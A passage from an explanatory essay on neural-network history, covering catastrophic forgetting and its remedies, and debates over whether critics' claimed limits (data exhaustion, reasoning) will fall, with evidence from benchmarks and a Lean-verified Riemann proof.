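The second objection, that networks forget what they have learned when they are trained on something new, is easier to test. McCloskey and Cohen used backpropagation to train a small network on the 17 single-digit additions that include a 1, such as 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 additions that include a 2. It learned these without difficulty, but after a single round of the new sums it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse at first, even though these sums were in both sets.

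People forget too, so McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network the task from a 1959 memory experiment. Volunteers had learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners. After thorough practice on the second list, they still remembered about half of the first. The network's score on the first list fell to almost zero well before it had mastered the second. Changing the number of hidden units or the step size didn't solve the problem. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting catastrophic interference.

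A unit with two weights and no threshold shows the cause. Suppose an old example has inputs 1 and 1 and the label 1. Training from zero gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which produce the correct output. A new example has inputs 1 and 0 and the label 0. Its second input is 0, so training on it changes only the first weight, which falls from 0.5 to 0. The output for the new example is then correct, but the output for the old one drops from 1 to 0.5.

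In general, if learning a new example x′ changes its output by e, the output for an old example x changes by

e × (x · x′) / (x′ · x′),

where x · x′ is the sum of the products of matching inputs. The old answer is safe only if this overlap is zero. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share whatever units stand for 5, and in a network with hidden layers nearly all examples share some weights.

A network forgets because different examples share the same units. Giving each example its own units would prevent this, but then learning from one example would not help with another. The network could not, for instance, use what it learned from some people's handwriting to recognize a stranger's.

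### Ways to keep old knowledge

In the example, weights of 0 and 1 would give both correct answers, and the simplest way to find them is to keep training on the old example alongside the new one. If training alternates between the two, the error left on the old example is 0.5 after the first round and halves with each further round. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and replaying them to the cortex, which learns more slowly.

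Replay works for language models as well. InstructGPT's developers mixed some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning, because the model otherwise got worse at standard language tasks. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues updated existing models with hundreds of billions of words of new text. With some old text mixed in and a suitable schedule for the step size, the updated models matched models trained from scratch on all the data. A mix with 5% old text was enough when the old and new text were both English, and 25% was enough when the new text was German. The drawback is that developers have to keep the old data and pay to process some of it again.

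Another remedy protects the weights that matter most to old tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method of this kind in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = new loss + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ measures how strongly the old answers depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With this method, one network learned ten Atari games in turn without losing most of its skill at the earlier ones, but it did worse than ten separate networks.

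The two-weight example shows one reason. Both weights matter equally to the old answer, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, the first weight settles at 0.25 and the second stays at 0.5. The old output is then 0.75 instead of 1, and the new one is 0.25 instead of 0. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't reflect that raising the second weight would make up for lowering the first.

Most developers avoid catastrophic forgetting by mixing all the training data in random order, so that there is no old task to forget. AlexNet learned its 1,000 categories this way, and language-model pre-training uses the same approach. But the resulting language model has no information about events after its training text was collected, and later stages of training can still cause forgetting.

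### Learning after release

The usual way to give a model new facts is to put them in its prompt without changing its weights, so nothing already stored in the weights is overwritten. A user can put a document in the prompt, or a program can search a database and insert what it finds. Assistants that remember their users mostly do so by saving notes and adding them to later conversations.

Learning in the prompt is also less easily disrupted by the order of examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that, like people, did better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed up. Such grouping causes trouble when a network has to store the examples in its weights. However, the prompt has a limited length, a search through stored notes may miss the relevant one, and notes are a poor substitute for a skill that takes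 thousands of hours of practice.

Changing the weights safely is still a research problem. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, taught a language model new facts and then retested it on trivia questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, but by 11% when the model stored knowledge in many separate slots and training updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. This method applies the old idea of reducing overlap to a small part of the network, so that the rest can go on generalising.

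Over a long sequence of tasks, a network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem McCloskey and Cohen did not report. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a network to tell apart one pair of ImageNet categories after another. Its accuracy on each new pair fell from about 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a network without hidden layers would get. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the decline.

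Some companies do update a model's weights after release. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes programming tools, described retraining its code-completion model several times a day based on which suggestions users accepted. The model performs one narrow task and is constantly trained on new examples of it, so it has much less to forget than a general assistant that learns from each user in turn.

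## What the record shows about later claims

Optimists about neural networks often argue that researchers got past the earlier limits critics named, so they will probably get past the next one too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024. He recalled experts saying that a network could learn grammar but not meaning, and that it could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph. The latest objections were that developers would run out of data and that models couldn't reason. Each time, he said, developers had either found a way around the problem or got past it by making the models bigger.

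Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Since the 1960s, critics have repeatedly named things that neural networks could not do.
2. Each time, networks later did them.
3. The limits that critics name today are of the same kind.
4. So networks will probably pass these limits as well, and soon.

Amodei acknowledged that "nothing but inductive inference" suggested that the next two years would be like the last ten. He also runs a company that needs investors to believe they will be.

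In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, gives a reason why claimed limits tend to fall, though he does not predict that the next one will. He points out that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to eliminate failures. A reported failure is therefore a worse guide to the next model than a reported success. This argument is better than simply extrapolating from past limits because it also suggests where to expect exceptions. Developers can't easily work on a failure they can't measure, and they have little reason to spend money on one that no customer notices.

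Gary Marcus, whose 2018 objection about data came up earlier, has been the most persistent opponent. The "scaling laws" behind the optimism describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its developers add data, weights and computing power. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus wrote that these laws were mere observations that might not hold forever, much like Moore's law about the growth of computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He thought scaling might already be faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

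### Which cases get counted

Some of the limits that critics claimed still hold. Networks still forget old tasks when developers train them only on new ones, and they still need far more words than a child hears. Lists like Amodei's leave out such cases because only limits that have been overcome make good stories.

The record is selective about methods too. Widrow's Madaline, Rosen's Minos and Hinton's Boltzmann machine all met obstacles their inventors couldn't overcome. Marcus names other approaches that AI researchers once favoured, including expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), Bayesian networks and IBM's Watson. People tell the history of neural networks in such detail because the networks eventually succeeded.

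A method could have a perfect record by chance. Suppose 32 methods face five obstacles in turn, and each method has a 50% chance of getting past each obstacle. On average, one method will get past all five, but its chance of getting past a sixth will still be 50%.

But methods probably differ in quality, so a perfect record is some evidence that a method will pass the next obstacle. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one method in ten is strong, with a 90% chance of passing each obstacle, and the rest are weak, with a 50% chance. A strong method passes five obstacles 59% of the time and a weak one 3% of the time. About 68% of the methods with perfect records are then strong, and the average chance of passing the sixth obstacle among methods with perfect records is 77%. Selection therefore weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

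It is also unclear which method this record is evidence about, because the name "neural network" covers Rosenblatt's perceptron, LeCun's digit reader and a language model that writes out its reasoning and runs programs. Minsky and Papert were right about the limits of perceptrons, and researchers got past those limits by changing the method. The record therefore supports the prediction that researchers will find something that works and that people will still call it a neural network, but it gives much less support to the idea that today's method only needs to be scaled up.

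Marcus (2026) defended his essay along these lines in a post on X in May 2026. He wrote that he had argued only that scaling pure language models would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly a person's range of abilities. In his view, developers would also need symbolic tools, and he counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as a hybrid because it uses code interpreters and ordinary program code.

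He did call for hybrids in 2022, so this is partly fair. But he also wrote that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. The network is more than a tiny part of a system like Claude Code, because it determines which programs to write and when to run them.

Marcus's own verdicts on the essay have mostly been generous. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, published in March 2024, he marked nearly every claim "still true" and said he would have softened the title only slightly, because progress in some directions isn't progress in all. He later conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work. By late 2025, he was saying in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the field had accepted his view of scaling.

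### Dates and waiting times

Optimists have a poor record of predicting when advances will arrive. In 1958 the navy expected a perceptron that could walk and talk, but it did not arrive on time. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

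Forecasts can also be too cautious. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

The older problems took a long time to solve. Twenty-five years passed between Hawkins's account of the hidden-unit problem and the experiments of 1986. LSTM came six years after Hochreiter's analysis of the vanishing gradient, and image networks with more than a hundred layers came 24 years after it. Someone who predicted in 1965 that researchers would learn to train hidden units was right, but would have waited 21 years for the 1986 experiments.

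Some recently claimed limits were overcome much sooner. GPT-3 could use a newly defined word in 2020, two years after Marcus said deep learning had no mechanism for it. Far more people and money now go into removing such failures, so faster progress is plausible, but a few recent cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The record provides much better support for expecting such limits to be overcome eventually than for expecting them to be overcome soon.

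### From one network to all networks

Critics' own recurring mistake is to conclude that all networks will fail because one kind does. Minsky and Papert based a hunch about networks with many layers on theorems about perceptrons, and Geman and colleagues drew conclusions about networks in general from networks with 24 hidden units.

Bowman found the same pattern in language research. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. People weren't fooled, but the score of the best system in their study fell from 81 to 39. Networks from 2018 and 2019 scored 64 and 69 on the altered test, cutting the error roughly in half. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

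Part of the cause is delay. Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pre-trained language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while a newer model of much the same design scored 96%.

Even a sound proof can mislead people in this way. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is a relation between language and the world outside it. But on that definition a flawless translation program would also lack meaning, so the proof doesn't predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks, although other researchers cited it as though it did.

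He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. This rule helps judge two recent claims.

### Running out of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text people have made public. They projected that, if trends continued, developers would be training on roughly all of that text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This would happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrained" their models, that is, used more text than is most efficient for a model's size.

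Estimates of the stock of text are rough, but this affects the date it would run out less than one might expect, because demand grows exponentially. If the stock were 300 trillion words, a training set of 10 trillion words that doubled every year would reach that size in about five years. A stock twice as large would last only a year longer.

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, said that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, because computing power kept growing but the supply of data from the internet did not. He suggested that progress might continue through agents, artificially generated data and more computation when a model answers.

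Amodei had already said that autumn that he did not expect a lack of data to limit progress. He accepted that much of the internet's text is repetitive or written to rank well in search engines, but expected models to generate useful data themselves. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go better than people by playing only against itself. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he distinguished a practical problem, such as a lack of data, from a fault in the underlying theory. This is a good distinction because a shortage of text doesn't show what a network could learn if it had more.

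As of the end of 2026, the forecast period has just begun, so it is too early to say whether the estimate of the stock was right. But progress hasn't stopped, and DeepSeek-R1, which learned from its own checked solutions, came out a month after Sutskever's talk.

Models have since improved greatly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The supply of human writing can't have grown much in 14 months, so most of that gain must have come from better training, more computation or other kinds of data.

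Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can often check the answers, so developers can easily produce new training data. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a history essay this way. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says a Stanford study published in November found that scaling is hitting limits. That could be true of adding more text without contradicting the FrontierMath results.

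The record reflects well on Villalobos and colleagues, who made a conditional forecast about a resource and named generated data and more efficient learning as possible ways to keep improving. Anyone who read the forecast as a prediction that progress would stop by now was wrong.

### Whether models can reason

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned whether "reasoning models", which write out long chains of thought before they answer, really reason. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

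The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

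Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, found a clear error. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but the models received a score of zero for not solving those versions.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model could write more than how well it could reason. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks would exceed the models' 64,000-token output limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always got it right.

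These Hanoi arguments are weaker than the river-crossing one. Lawsen admits that most models failed before nine disks, when answers were still far below the length limit, and that he ran only a few trials. The program is also a textbook exercise that a model may have seen many times in training, so writing it doesn't show that the model could carry out the moves.

A simpler explanation for the sudden collapse may be that longer outputs give the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each token right with probability p and never corrects itself, it writes T tokens without a mistake with probability pᵀ. The table assumes an average of one mistake per 1,000 tokens.

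| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% |

A constant, fairly low error rate can therefore look like a hard limit. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, so Shojaee and colleagues had found something real about the models of early 2025, but they were wrong to treat it as a fundamental limit.

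In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The title is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a 2021 label for language models that Marcus had quoted with approval in his essay. Zvi reports that the Lean community has verified the proof.

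A proof of that length is hard to reconcile with the claim that models fundamentally can't reason exactly over many steps. But unlike the puzzle tests, Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so the model can try again and its mistakes don't build up.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it will carry over to other fields. Alpöge guided the work for months, and it relied on a human-written library of more than two million lines of mathematics in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus is right to be cautious, but his comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is less convincing because Claude is a general-purpose model and Deep Blue could only play chess.

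Marcus's main complaints are now that models cost too much to train and run, and that they may not become reliable fast enough to justify the investment (Marcus, 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling*). Researchers can measure reliability, but whether AI companies can make a profit is a separate question from what networks can do.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each averaged 86%, and it was 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked ninth.

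If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt.

Errors in reading pictures account for 73% of these wrong answers, so most of the mistakes don't look like failures of reasoning. Letting a model think for longer also helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle in which a key detail had been changed. These errors are closer to what critics mean when they say that models only match patterns.

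Under Bowman's rule, the test needs a warning, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail in everyday use. The human comparison is also incomplete, because nobody tested whether people could answer all four variants correctly four times in a row. On a single try, individual people got 91% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got.
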